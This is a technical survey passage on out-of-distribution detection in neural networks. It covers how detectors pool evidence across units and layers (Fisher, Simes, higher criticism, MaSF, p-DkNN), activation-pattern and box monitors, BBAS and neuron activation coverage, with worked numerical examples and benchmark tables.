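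A detector that predicts the spacecraft's next state and scores the prediction error had the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, but it took an average of 271.9 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. A detector that uses simple statistics of recent steps had an AUROC of 83.9% and took 49.2 steps. For one fault, a sudden change in how strongly the spacecraft moves, the delays were 297.3 and 26.9 steps respectively, although the AUROCs were only three points apart.

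Much of the difference between the detectors comes from their thresholds. The prediction-error detector raised an alarm only when its score exceeded its highest value on held-out normal data, whereas most of the others used a high percentile. A lower threshold would have produced earlier alarms but more false ones. The results come from a single simulated environment with 20 faulty landings per fault, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to other systems.

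Mittag and colleagues also found a misleadingly high AUROC for a score that measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart. The score separated the steps after a fault from those before it with an AUROC of 90.1%. But it also separated later steps from earlier ones on fault-free landings, with an AUROC of 81.2%, because it tends to rise during every landing. At the same time steps, it separated faulty landings from fault-free ones with an AUROC of only 53.9%, close to chance. A fixed threshold on this score would mostly flag steps near the end of a landing.

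## Pooling weak evidence from many units

A detector should add up the deviations of many units when the novelty is dense and look for one extreme value when it is sparse. An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter.

### One hundred independent units

Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations on ID inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a dense OOD input, the mean of every unit rises to 0.3. On a sparse OOD input, the mean of one unit rises to 5 and the other 99 have the same distribution as on ID inputs.

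If a score is normally distributed on both ID and OOD inputs, its AUROC has a simple formula, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard normal distribution below $x$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

One unit that shifts by 0.3 is nearly useless alone, with an AUROC of $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt2)=58\%$, but the sum of all 100 units is much more useful. The variances of independent units add, so on ID inputs the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{100}=10$. On dense OOD inputs, its mean is $100\times0.3=30$ and its standard deviation is still 10.

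$$\Phi\left(\frac{30}{\sqrt{10^2+10^2}}\right)=\Phi(2.12)=98\%$$

Pooling multiplied the signal by 100 and the noise by only 10.

Now suppose the detector counts the units above zero, which reduces each unit to a yes or no before adding. On an ID input each unit is above zero with probability 0.5, so the count has mean 50 and variance $100\times0.5\times0.5=25$. On a dense OOD input the probability is $\Phi(0.3)=0.618$, so the mean is 61.8 and the variance is $100\times0.618\times0.382=23.6$.

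$$\Phi\left(\frac{61.8-50}{\sqrt{25+23.6}}\right)=\Phi(1.69)=95\%$$

Cutting every unit at zero costs only three points, because the total over 100 units is still graded.

The last detector raises an alarm if any unit exceeds 3. Its output is binary, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

- An ID unit exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. All 100 stay below with probability $0.99865^{100}=0.874$, which is the specificity.
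- A unit shifted by 0.3 exceeds 3 with probability $1-\Phi(2.7)=0.00347$. At least one of 100 does so with probability $1-0.99653^{100}=0.293$, which is the sensitivity.
- The AUROC is $(0.293+0.874)/2=58\%$, no better than a single unit.

When the novelty is sparse, the order reverses and the alarm has the higher AUROC. The shifted unit adds 5 to the sum, whose standard deviation is still 10, so the AUROC of the sum is $\Phi(5/14.1)=\Phi(0.35)=64\%$. The alarm misses the novel input only if the shifted unit stays below 3, which has probability $\Phi(-2)=0.023$, and the other 99 units also stay below 3, which has probability 0.875. The probability of a miss is therefore 0.020, so the sensitivity is 0.980. With a specificity of 0.874, the AUROC of the alarm is $(0.980+0.874)/2=93\%$.

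| Score | Dense novelty | Sparse novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 98% | 64% |
| Number of units above zero | 95% | 53% |
| Alarm if any unit exceeds 3 | 58% | 93% |
| Largest activation, kept as a number | 70% | 99% |

The last row (from numerical integration) separates the effects of grading and pooling, which the alarm mixes. In the dense case, keeping the largest activation as a graded score instead of cutting it at 3 recovers 12 points, but the sum still does much better because the largest activation leaves out the other 99 units. In the sparse case, the graded maximum beats every other score. Grading therefore helped in both cases, while pooling by addition helped only in the dense one.

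More generally, if $k$ of $n$ independent units shift by $\delta$, the mean of their sum moves by $k\delta/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. A single unit would have to shift by 30 to move the sum as much as 100 units that each shift by 0.3. Adding uninformative units also makes the sum a worse score. With 1,000 units of which one shifts by 5, the AUROC of the sum falls to 54%, whereas an alarm with its threshold raised from 3 to 4 still reaches 91%.

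### What a small correlation does

Units in a real network are not independent. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.1, on ID and OOD inputs alike. The variance of the sum now includes a term for each of the $100\times99$ ordered pairs:

$$100 + 100\times99\times0.1 = 1{,}090$$

The standard deviation rises from 10 to 33. A dense OOD input still moves the mean by 30, so the AUROC falls from 98% to

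$$\Phi\left(\frac{30}{\sqrt{2\times1{,}090}}\right)=\Phi(0.64)=74\%$$

A correlation of 0.1 would look negligible on a scatter plot of two units, but the shared part of the noise does not average out, so adding units hardly helps. Ten such units give 69%, one hundred give 74%, and the limit for infinitely many is 75%. Changing the weighting does not help either, because the plain sum is already the best possible score when all correlations and shifts are equal. For dense novelty, the number of units is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a layer holds.

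### Fisher, Simes and higher criticism

Real units differ in scale and distribution, so the largest activations dominate a raw sum. To combine separate tests, statisticians first convert each measurement to a p-value, here one per unit. They then combine the $m$ p-values $q_1,\dots,q_m$ into one test of whether anything is unusual.

Fisher's test adds their logarithms:

$$T_{\text{Fisher}} = -2\sum_{i=1}^m \log q_i$$

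Many slightly small p-values give a large total, so the total is good at detecting signals spread across many units. If the p-values are independent, the total on ID inputs follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom.

Simes's test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and takes

$$T_{\text{Simes}} = \min_i \frac{m}{i}\,q_{(i)}$$

where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. One very small p-value is enough, so it suits sparse signals. The result is itself a valid p-value when the inputs are independent. It is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level $\alpha$ would flag at least one of the $m$ values.

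Two invented sets of four independent p-values show the difference.

| p-values | Fisher, as a p-value | Simes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 0.004, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.016 |

At the 5% level, Fisher would reject the first set and Simes the second.

Higher criticism, which the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004, covers the ground between them. It asks whether too many p-values fall below a cut-off, and tries every cut-off that the data offer:

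$$HC = \max_i \frac{i/m - q_{(i)}}{\sqrt{q_{(i)}\left(1-q_{(i)}\right)/m}}$$

In practice the maximum usually runs over only the smaller half of the p-values. Suppose 14 of 100 units have p-values of at most 0.05. The expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.18, so the term for this cut-off is $(14-5)/2.18=4.1$. Each term counts the units that pass one threshold, but the method doesn't depend on choosing a single correct threshold.

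Donoho and Jin studied the case where a fraction $m^{-\beta}$ of $m$ units shifts by $\sqrt{2r\log m}$. For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, there is a threshold for $r$ below which no test can beat guessing as $m$ grows. Higher criticism works whenever $r$ is above that threshold, and it does not require $\beta$ or $r$ to be known. A test based on the largest activation works over the same range of $r$ only if $\beta$ is at least 3/4. For 100 units, $\beta=1/2$ corresponds to 10 shifted units and $\beta=3/4$ to about 3. These results assume very large $m$ and independent units, so they are a rough guide for one layer of a network.

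None of the three tests is best for every pattern of novelty. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* that every reasonable OOD detector is the most powerful one for some OOD distribution, and that the test distribution is unknown.

### A p-value for each channel, combined twice

Haroush and colleagues use both Fisher's and Simes's tests. Their detector, MaSF (for max, Simes, Fisher), works on a trained image classifier without changing it.

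1. It reduces each channel's activation map, which has one value per position in the image, to its largest value.
2. It compares this value with those of training images from the class that the network predicted. The share of training images in the nearer tail gives the channel's p-value, so an unusually low activation counts as much as an unusually high one.
3. Within each layer, it combines the p-values of the channels by Simes's test.
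4. Across layers, it combines the results by Fisher's test.
5. It compares the Fisher total with the totals of held-out ID images of the same class. The share that are at least as large is the final p-value.

The last step is the conformal calibration described earlier. It also accounts for dependence between layers, which would make the chi-square distribution wrong. If layers tend to deviate together on ID images as well, the held-out totals already include that variation.

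Simes's test has a practical advantage over taking the smallest p-value in each layer. With 500 training images per class, an ID image looks more extreme than all of them in a given channel about once in 500 times. In a layer with 512 independent channels, this would happen in at least one channel for 64% of ID images, so the smallest p-value would be almost useless for detection. Multiplying it by 512, the Bonferroni correction, would raise every result to 1. Simes's test also corrects for the number of channels, but it gives a smaller p-value when several are extreme.

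### Which combination worked best

Haroush and colleagues tried every combination of the two tests, with either the maximum or the mean of each activation map. They used two networks, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers, with three OOD sets per training set. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged when the threshold flags 5% of ID inputs. The table gives the average detection rate over the 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, with the standard deviation in brackets.

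| Across layers | Across channels | Maximum of each activation map | Mean of each activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% (4.7) | 91.1% (8.6) |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% (4.9) | 89.8% (8.8) |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% (5.9) | 87.9% (9.5) |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% (10.7) | 80.1% (14.3) |

Within an activation map, the maximum beats the mean by 5 to 10 points in every matched pair, so novelty is usually a strong response at a few positions. Across layers, Fisher beats Simes in all four comparisons, which suggests that abnormal activity persists from layer to layer. Across channels, Simes beats Fisher in all four comparisons, but the margin is only about one point when Fisher is used across layers.

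Haroush and colleagues mention two possible explanations for Simes's advantage across channels. Novelty may be sparse, with only a few channels deviating, or the channels may be so correlated that adding them up gains little. Another of their experiments favours correlation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, the detection rate fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%, and with 5% it was 94.5%. If a few channels carried the evidence, a random tenth would usually miss them. The result looks more like the correlated units above, where the first few provide most of the evidence in the whole layer.

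Discarding units can improve detection. Haroush and colleagues replaced the Simes step with a Mahalanobis distance for each layer, which requires estimating how every pair of channels varies together. When they estimated this separately for each class, the detection rate averaged 74.2%, and it was zero on all three OOD sets for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. There were too few images per class to estimate so many correlations. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the average to 87.5%, although this was the best of the sampling rates they tried.

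### One layer against all layers

The largest gain came from pooling layers. Haroush and colleagues' detector had an average detection rate of 96.4% with all layers, but 64.7% with the best single layer near the end of the network. MSP reached 46.7%. GRAM, which adds up how far correlations between channels fall outside their training range, reached 94.9% but took about 35 times as long to compute its statistic.

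Some of the gain may come from how the OOD images were made. The benchmark used versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes) that Liang and colleagues had shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024), in *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, found that the linear interpolation common in earlier work, including Liang and colleagues', leaves severe aliasing artefacts that make such images easy to detect. Early layers respond to fine texture, so they should be good at detecting these artefacts.

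Haroush and colleagues' results on cropped LSUN images, which weren't shrunk, fit this explanation. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF caught 97.2% of the shrunken images but only 47.8% of the cropped ones, while MSP's detection rate rose from 16.6% to 28.4%. Cropping also changes what the picture shows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the artefacts, but it shows that a multi-layer detection rate above 95% on this benchmark may not carry over to other images of the same scenes.

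Pooling all layers hurt detection of near-OOD inputs. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF caught 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a false alarm rate of 5%, barely better than flagging at random, while MSP caught 17.6%. Early layers detect edges and colours that both datasets share, so their p-values add noise but no signal to Fisher's total, like the 99 unshifted units in the sparse example. On far-OOD inputs, MaSF can do better than MSP. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected all images of random normal noise, while MSP detected none and had an AUROC of 36.7%.

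One remedy is to give the last layer more weight. Haroush and colleagues fixed its share of Fisher's total at values from 5% to 75%. Raising it from 5% to 50% increased the average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 70.0% to 75.8%, still below MSP's 82.0%. The same change lowered the average detection rate on the main benchmark from 96.7% to 72.2%. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate fell to zero because 500 images per class gave p-values too coarse to separate ID from OOD inputs in the last layer. A share of 25% kept most of the near-OOD gain and lowered the detection rate on the main benchmark by 2.5 points, but choosing it requires knowing which kind of OOD input to expect.

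### The guarantee, and where it doesn't apply

MaSF outputs a p-value, so its false alarm rate is bounded. Haroush and colleagues prove two versions of this bound, both of which require calibration images independent of the training set.

In one version, the detector computes a p-value for every known class and flags the image only if the largest is at most $\alpha$. An ID image belongs to one of these classes, and the largest p-value is at least as large as the one for its true class, so the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$.

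In the other, cheaper version, the detector tests only the class that the network predicted. If the network is wrong, an ID image may look very strange for that class, so the bound has to allow for errors:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha\,P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{incorrect})$$

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is $0.05\times0.95+0.05=9.75\%$. At 75% accuracy, it is 28.75%. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the detector flags every misclassified image. Flagging those images may be desirable anyway.

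Neither version of the guarantee was used for the benchmark results. To match the setup of competing methods, Haroush and colleagues estimated every distribution from the network's own training images, then set the threshold on the ID test images to flag exactly 5% of them. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so p-values based on training images can be too small. On ResNet-34, they were too small over part of their range.

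A separate experiment therefore kept the guarantee in place, using 800 held-out images per class for calibration and 200 to check the p-values. It left out CIFAR-100, which had too few images. The p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be for ID inputs. The average detection rate over the remaining 12 dataset pairs was 98.1%, the same as in the benchmark setting without the guarantee.

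The limit on false alarms holds however correlated the layers are, but correlation still weakens detection. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers in both networks, and between distant layers in the DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly. As with the correlated units, these correlations widen the spread of Fisher's total on ID inputs. They suggest this is one reason GRAM did better than MaSF on some DenseNet tests, such as detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-100 network (89.3% against 83.7%). Applying Fisher's test within groups of weakly correlated layers and combining the groups with Simes's test improved the results only slightly.

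### Averaging p-values

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses a pooling rule that stays valid without any calibration for dependence. At each layer, the method finds the labelled validation images whose representations are nearest to that of the new input, then tests whether the neighbours from one class are significantly closer than those from another. A small p-value is evidence that the input belongs to a class, and the method withholds its answer if no class has a small enough p-value. It can therefore reject an input without evidence that the input is unusual, whereas MaSF requires such evidence.

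To combine layers, the method averages their p-values and doubles the result. This is valid however the layers depend on one another, but weak evidence no longer accumulates, because the combined p-value is always at least twice the smallest layer's p-value. For example, ten layers that each give 0.1 yield 0.2, whereas Fisher's test would give 0.0008 if the layers were independent.

Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is conservative. A strict version rejected 10% of ordinary handwritten digits, which the network classified with about 99% accuracy. They loosened it by giving deeper layers more weight, then compared it with DkNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method, and with a threshold on the network's confidence. For the comparison, they adjusted all three methods to accept about the same share of ID inputs (89% to 96%, depending on the dataset). The table shows how many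 OOD inputs each method accepted on four of the eight dataset pairs.

| ID data | OOD data | Network confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |

Lower values are better, and each method performed best in at least one case. Using all layers greatly improved results for the clothing and house-number networks but worsened them for the traffic-sign network, where plain confidence accepted the fewest OOD inputs.

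Agreement among neighbours also misses inputs that lie far from all the training data but are still clearly closest to one class. Dziedzic and colleagues add a second check, which rejects an input if it is too far outside the region that the predicted class occupies. In a test with artificial two-dimensional data, this check caused every rejection of a far-away cluster. For a cluster placed between the known classes, it caused 47% of rejections, and inconclusive p-values caused the other 53%.

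### Layer scores as a curve

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the scores from successive layers as a curve that each input traces through the network. At every layer they project the input's representation onto the average representation of each class and weight the results by the softmax probabilities. This gives one number per layer, which they divide by its largest value on the training data. The final score is the inner product of this curve with the average training curve $\bar u$:

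$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\phi_\ell(x)\,\bar u_\ell$$

Here $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the scaled score at layer $\ell$, and a low total indicates an OOD input. The total is a weighted sum that gives more weight to layers with higher typical scores. The order of the layers doesn't matter, since shuffling them the same way in both curves would leave the total unchanged. Dadalto and colleagues note that the score is equivalent to a linear model.

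With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the method had an average AUROC of 94.5% on a ResNet-50, against 93.0% for ReAct, the best of twelve competing methods. On a vision transformer, it reached 86.8%, below the 88.2% of a Mahalanobis distance on the second-to-last layer alone. An experiment on a DenseNet-121 compared ways of combining the same layer scores to measure the effect of pooling itself.

| Score | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Textures | Average over four OOD sets |
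|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer only | 95.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Euclidean distance over all layers | 88.8% | 95.6% | 86.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance over all layers | 82.8% | 93.5% | 80.1% |
| Inner product with the average curve | 92.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |

All three multi-layer scores improved AUROC on textures and lowered it on iNaturalist. On average, only the inner product beat the single layer, by 1.9 points. Two standard outlier detectors trained on the curves also did worse than the single layer. The Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlation between layers, did worst. Whether pooling helped therefore depended on the rule for combining the layers' evidence.

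### Taking the most suspicious layer

If different inputs look strange at different depths, adding up scores across layers dilutes the signal. Wang and colleagues therefore use the highest score from any layer as the novelty score. They train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data, on each layer's output, and standardise each layer's features to make the scores comparable.

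On a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR, the fifth layer was best at detecting house numbers and the last was best for LSUN scenes, so no single layer chosen in advance would be best for both. On a mixture of five OOD sets, taking the maximum score across layers beat every individual layer of this network. Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC 8.21% higher, over all their tests, than the second-best of four other methods. Their training changes the classifier as well as the detectors, so some of that improvement may come from the changed classifier.

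Thresholding each layer's score lets the detector stop before the remaining layers run. Wang and colleagues convert each score to a probability and count a vote for OOD if it exceeds 0.99. If 16 independent layers each voted wrongly on 1% of ID inputs, stopping at the first vote would cause false alarms on 15% of them. Requiring two votes would cut this to 1.1%, but real layers are correlated, so wrong votes coincide more often. Wang and colleagues choose the number of votes using 500 OOD images. Early stopping saved up to 99.1% of the computation on simple OOD images such as textures and plain colours, with similar detection quality.

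### Layers that disagree

More recent work gives further reason to doubt that a fixed rule suits every layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studies zero-shot classifiers, which have not been trained on the classes they must recognise. It reports that, for these classifiers, a single intermediate layer brings at best marginal and inconsistent gains over the final layer, so its experiments on combining layers always include the final layer.

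*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that different kinds of OOD input produce the strongest response in different layers. Early layers look especially useful for covariate shift, which changes the low-level appearance that those layers encode. Some of the layers that best separate ID from OOD inputs give OOD inputs lower energy, the reverse of the usual direction. Summing energies across layers would count strong evidence of novelty from such a layer as evidence that the input is familiar. Two-sided p-values avoid this problem because they measure how far a value lies from the usual range in either direction.

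## Hard limits on activations and their graded replacements

The simplest way to describe a unit's usual behaviour is to record the values it took on the training data. Early monitors of hidden layers turned this record into hard limits and warned about any input whose activations crossed them. Later detectors instead count the violations or measure their size. Other methods use limits to remove or change activations before pooling.

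### Patterns of active units

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presents a monitor built from these on/off patterns and intended for automated driving.

1. It runs the training images through the finished network and records which units in a late layer are on, for every image that the network classifies correctly.
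2. It stores the patterns of each class separately.
3. It adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ units. (The number of differing units is the Hamming distance.)
4. For a new input, it warns if the pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class.

A layer of 40 units has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. Without the third step, the monitor would therefore warn about many ordinary images. With $\gamma=2$, each stored pattern also covers every pattern that differs from it in one or two units, for a total of $1+40+780=821$ patterns.

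The table shows results for a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits in a validation set. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Allowing more differences makes each warning more reliable, but the monitor then misses most errors. Cheng and colleagues measured errors on ordinary images, so these figures don't show how well the monitor would detect a new class.

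The monitor applies two thresholds, one that reduces each unit to on or off and one that turns the number of mismatched units into a warning. That number is already a graded score pooled over the layer, so removing the second threshold would give a graded detector with no other change. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, describes later OOD detectors that use the same binary patterns and count the mismatches directly.

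The first cut can also be made less severe. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per unit to record which interval its value falls in. But according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. For example, if four intervals are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, while moving from the second to the fourth changes only one.

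### Boxes around the training activations

For each class, the monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) groups the late-layer activations of correctly classified training images into clusters. It then draws a box around each cluster, bounded by the lowest and highest value of every unit. At run time, it accepts an input if its activations lie inside at least one box for the predicted class, and otherwise warns that the input may be novel. If the monitor watches several layers, the input must pass this test in all of them.

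In an illustrative toy network, training inputs of one class produced activations of 0 to 0.04 in one unit and 0.27 to 0.39 in another. The monitor would accept (0.02, 0.30) and reject (0.05, 0.30), treating the second input the same as (0.9, 0.9).

Thresholding MSP is a special case of this monitor in which the box covers the output layer, limits the predicted class's probability to between the threshold and 1, and leaves the other probabilities unrestricted.

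Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as novel. MSP thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Boxes also took less time and memory than on/off patterns. On handwritten digits, checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. With a layer of 84 units, the on/off monitor ran out of memory.

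Expanding the boxes to include test images of the known classes eliminated false alarms and often barely affected detection. The monitor can't reject an input used to draw its boxes, so the absence of false alarms was guaranteed. The small effect on detection is more informative, since it suggests that extra ID data can widen the boxes without letting in many novel images.

A hard box produces more false alarms in larger layers, as does a detector that uses the smallest p-value in a layer. MaSF, which combines p-values from every layer, avoids this problem by using Simes's test. If the box encloses 1,000 training images in a layer of 500 independent units, a new ID image falls outside any one unit's range with probability 2/1,001, but outside at least one of the 500 ranges with probability 63%. Requiring four exceedances for an alarm would reduce the false alarm rate to about 2%. Real units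 are correlated, which makes exceedances coincide more often, but the example shows why a larger layer needs either wider boxes or some tolerance for violations.

Widening the boxes gives a graded score. Let $v_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, and let $m_i$ and $h_i$ be the centre and half-width of its range. The box must grow by a factor of

$$s(x)=\max_i \frac{|v_i-m_i|}{h_i}$$

to contain the input. Henzinger and colleagues computed such factors in 2019 to choose the size of the boxes. For a digit network that knew five classes, boxes had to grow by 9% to avoid all false alarms. The single worst unit determines this score, so it suits sparse novelty, like the largest activation in the earlier example of 100 units.

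### Counting violations and measuring them

Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), from Yahiaoui and colleagues, adds up violations over all monitored values. For each convolutional channel, it records the highest and lowest values over the image and the share of positions where the channel is active. It also monitors the units of the last hidden layer. It scales each group of values except the shares to a vector of length 1, so the boxes limit the relative sizes of the activations and not their overall strength.

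BBAS clusters the training images of each class using only the shares of active positions, because clustering works poorly with many variables. It then draws the boxes using all the variables. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class.

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be monitored value $i$, and let $L_{c,i}$ and $U_{c,i}$ be its limits in cluster $c$. For a class $k$ with clusters $C_k$, the exceedance count is

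$$\text{EC}(x,k)=\min_{c\in C_k}\ \#\{i:\ \phi_i(x)<L_{c,i}\ \text{or}\ \phi_i(x)>U_{c,i}\}$$

The exceedance distance adds up how far each value lies outside its limits:

$$\text{ED}(x,k)=\min_{c\in C_k}\sum_i \max\big(L_{c,i}-\phi_i(x),\ \phi_i(x)-U_{c,i},\ 0\big)$$

Taking the minimum means an input needs to fit only one cluster of the class. A box of four units, each with a training range of 0 to 1, shows how the scores differ.

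| Activations | Hard box | Growth factor | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | outside | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | outside | 1.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | outside | 5.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The hard box gives the same result for all three inputs. The count is highest for the second input, where the novelty is dense, and is the same for the first and third. The distance is largest for the third input and also differs between the first two.

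Counting the values that fall outside a box is especially useful when clusters are small. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so BBAS forms 22 clusters of about 23 images each. If a new image were the 24th member of a cluster, on average one in 12 of its values would fall outside the box, or about 43 of the 512 in the last hidden layer alone. A yes-or-no check that rejected an image for any value outside the same boxes would probably reject nearly every image, ID or OOD.

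Yahiaoui and colleagues don't include the original yes-or-no monitor in their main results or appendices, so the benefit of a graded final score over a hard box remains unmeasured. They do compare two ways of treating each unit. The count records only whether the unit is inside or outside, while the distance keeps the size of the violation. The table gives AUROCs in per cent on the OpenOOD benchmarks. The weighted columns use a class-weighting step described below.

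| ID data and OOD type | Count | Distance | Weighted count | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 94.47 | 95.15 | 94.50 | 95.08 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 88.03 | 87.26 | 88.65 | 87.55 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 91.52 | 91.35 | 94.83 | 95.07 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 91.83 | 91.20 | 95.11 | 95.13 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.67 | 90.70 | 90.74 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 77.45 | 77.34 | 79.96 | 80.26 |
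| ImageNet-200, near | 79.91 | 79.93 | 83.58 | 84.09 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 75.54 | 74.31 | 78.60 | 77.90 |

Without weighting, the count does better than the distance in five of the eight rows, although Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the distance as typically slightly stronger. No gap exceeds 1.3 points. The distance's clearest win is on far-OOD for CIFAR-10, where its lead of 0.68 points exceeds the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the count's lead of 0.77 points is about as large as the variation between runs.

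Thresholding each unit therefore hurts detection only slightly here, as in the earlier example of 100 units, where reducing every unit to above or below zero lowered the AUROC by three points. The distance also weights values unevenly. The shares of active positions run from 0 to 1, but a vector with 512 entries and Euclidean norm 1 has a typical entry of about 0.04. One violation in a share can therefore add more to the distance than many violations elsewhere, whereas the count gives every value the same weight.

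### Weighting by class probability

Both scores depend on the predicted class, so they may be misleading if the network is unsure of its prediction. The weighted version of BBAS averages the score over all $K$ classes, using the network's softmax probabilities $p_k$ as weights:

$$\text{Agg}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\text{EC}(x,k)$$

Suppose two images each have 10 exceedances for truck, 40 for dog and 50 for cat. If the network gives these classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the first image, its weighted count is 10.7. If the probabilities for the second image are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its weighted count is 23. The second image scores higher even though its activations fit the boxes equally well.

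Weighting changes the CIFAR-10 results by less than 0.1 points, but on ImageNet-1K it improves the count's results by 3.3 points on far-OOD and 3.1 on near-OOD. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the larger gains on ImageNet to its many classes and varied images, which make a single predicted class a less reliable guide. The example suggests that weighting may also help by raising the score of any uncertain image, which brings output confidence into a score that otherwise relies on hidden units. Their experiments don't separate the two effects. Weighting matters more than the choice between count and distance on both ImageNet benchmarks and on near-OOD for CIFAR-100, but slightly less on far-OOD for CIFAR-100.

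Pooling more layers improved detection of far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 but worsened detection of near-OOD ones. With only the last hidden layer, the count had an AUROC of 83.48% on far-OOD and 79.62% on near-OOD. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each residual block (a group of layers) raised the far-OOD AUROC to 90.01% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC to 77.05%. MaSF had the same weakness on near-OOD inputs, and Yahiaoui and colleagues also attribute the loss to noise from earlier layers.

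### Coverage as a density

A box treats every value between its limits as equally familiar. If a unit's training values cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, a value of 0.5 is inside the range even though no training image produced a value near it. Drawing a separate box for each cluster reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023; not the group that proposed the energy score) replaces the range with a density. Coverage comes from software testing, where it measures how much of a program the tests have run. Earlier work applied this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of units that a set of inputs switches on. Neuron activation coverage (NAC) instead measures how often the training data produced each state of a unit.

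A unit's state combines its activation $z_n$ with its influence on the output:

$$\hat z_n=\sigma\!\left(z_n\,\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_n}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)$ measures how far the softmax probabilities $p$ are from uniform ones $u$, so it's large when the network is confident. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A unit that barely affects the output has a state near 0.5, as does every unit when the network is completely unsure.

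If $\kappa_n$ is the density of a unit's states on training data, its coverage is

$$\Phi_n(\hat z_n)=\frac{\min\big(\kappa_n(\hat z_n),\,r\big)}{r}$$

The detector averages coverage over the units of each layer, adds up these averages, and marks an input as OOD if the total is low. In practice, a histogram estimates the density. With 1,000 training images, 50 intervals and $r=1$, an interval that holds 20 or more images has full coverage. One that holds five has a coverage of 0.25, and an empty one has zero.

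The constant $r$ controls how graded each unit is. If $r$ is very small, any state that a couple of training images produced counts as fully covered, which is almost a yes-or-no record. If $r$ is 50, the cap has no effect, because a histogram with 50 intervals can't reach a higher density. Liu and colleagues varied $r$ for the last group of layers in a CIFAR-10 network:

| $r$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
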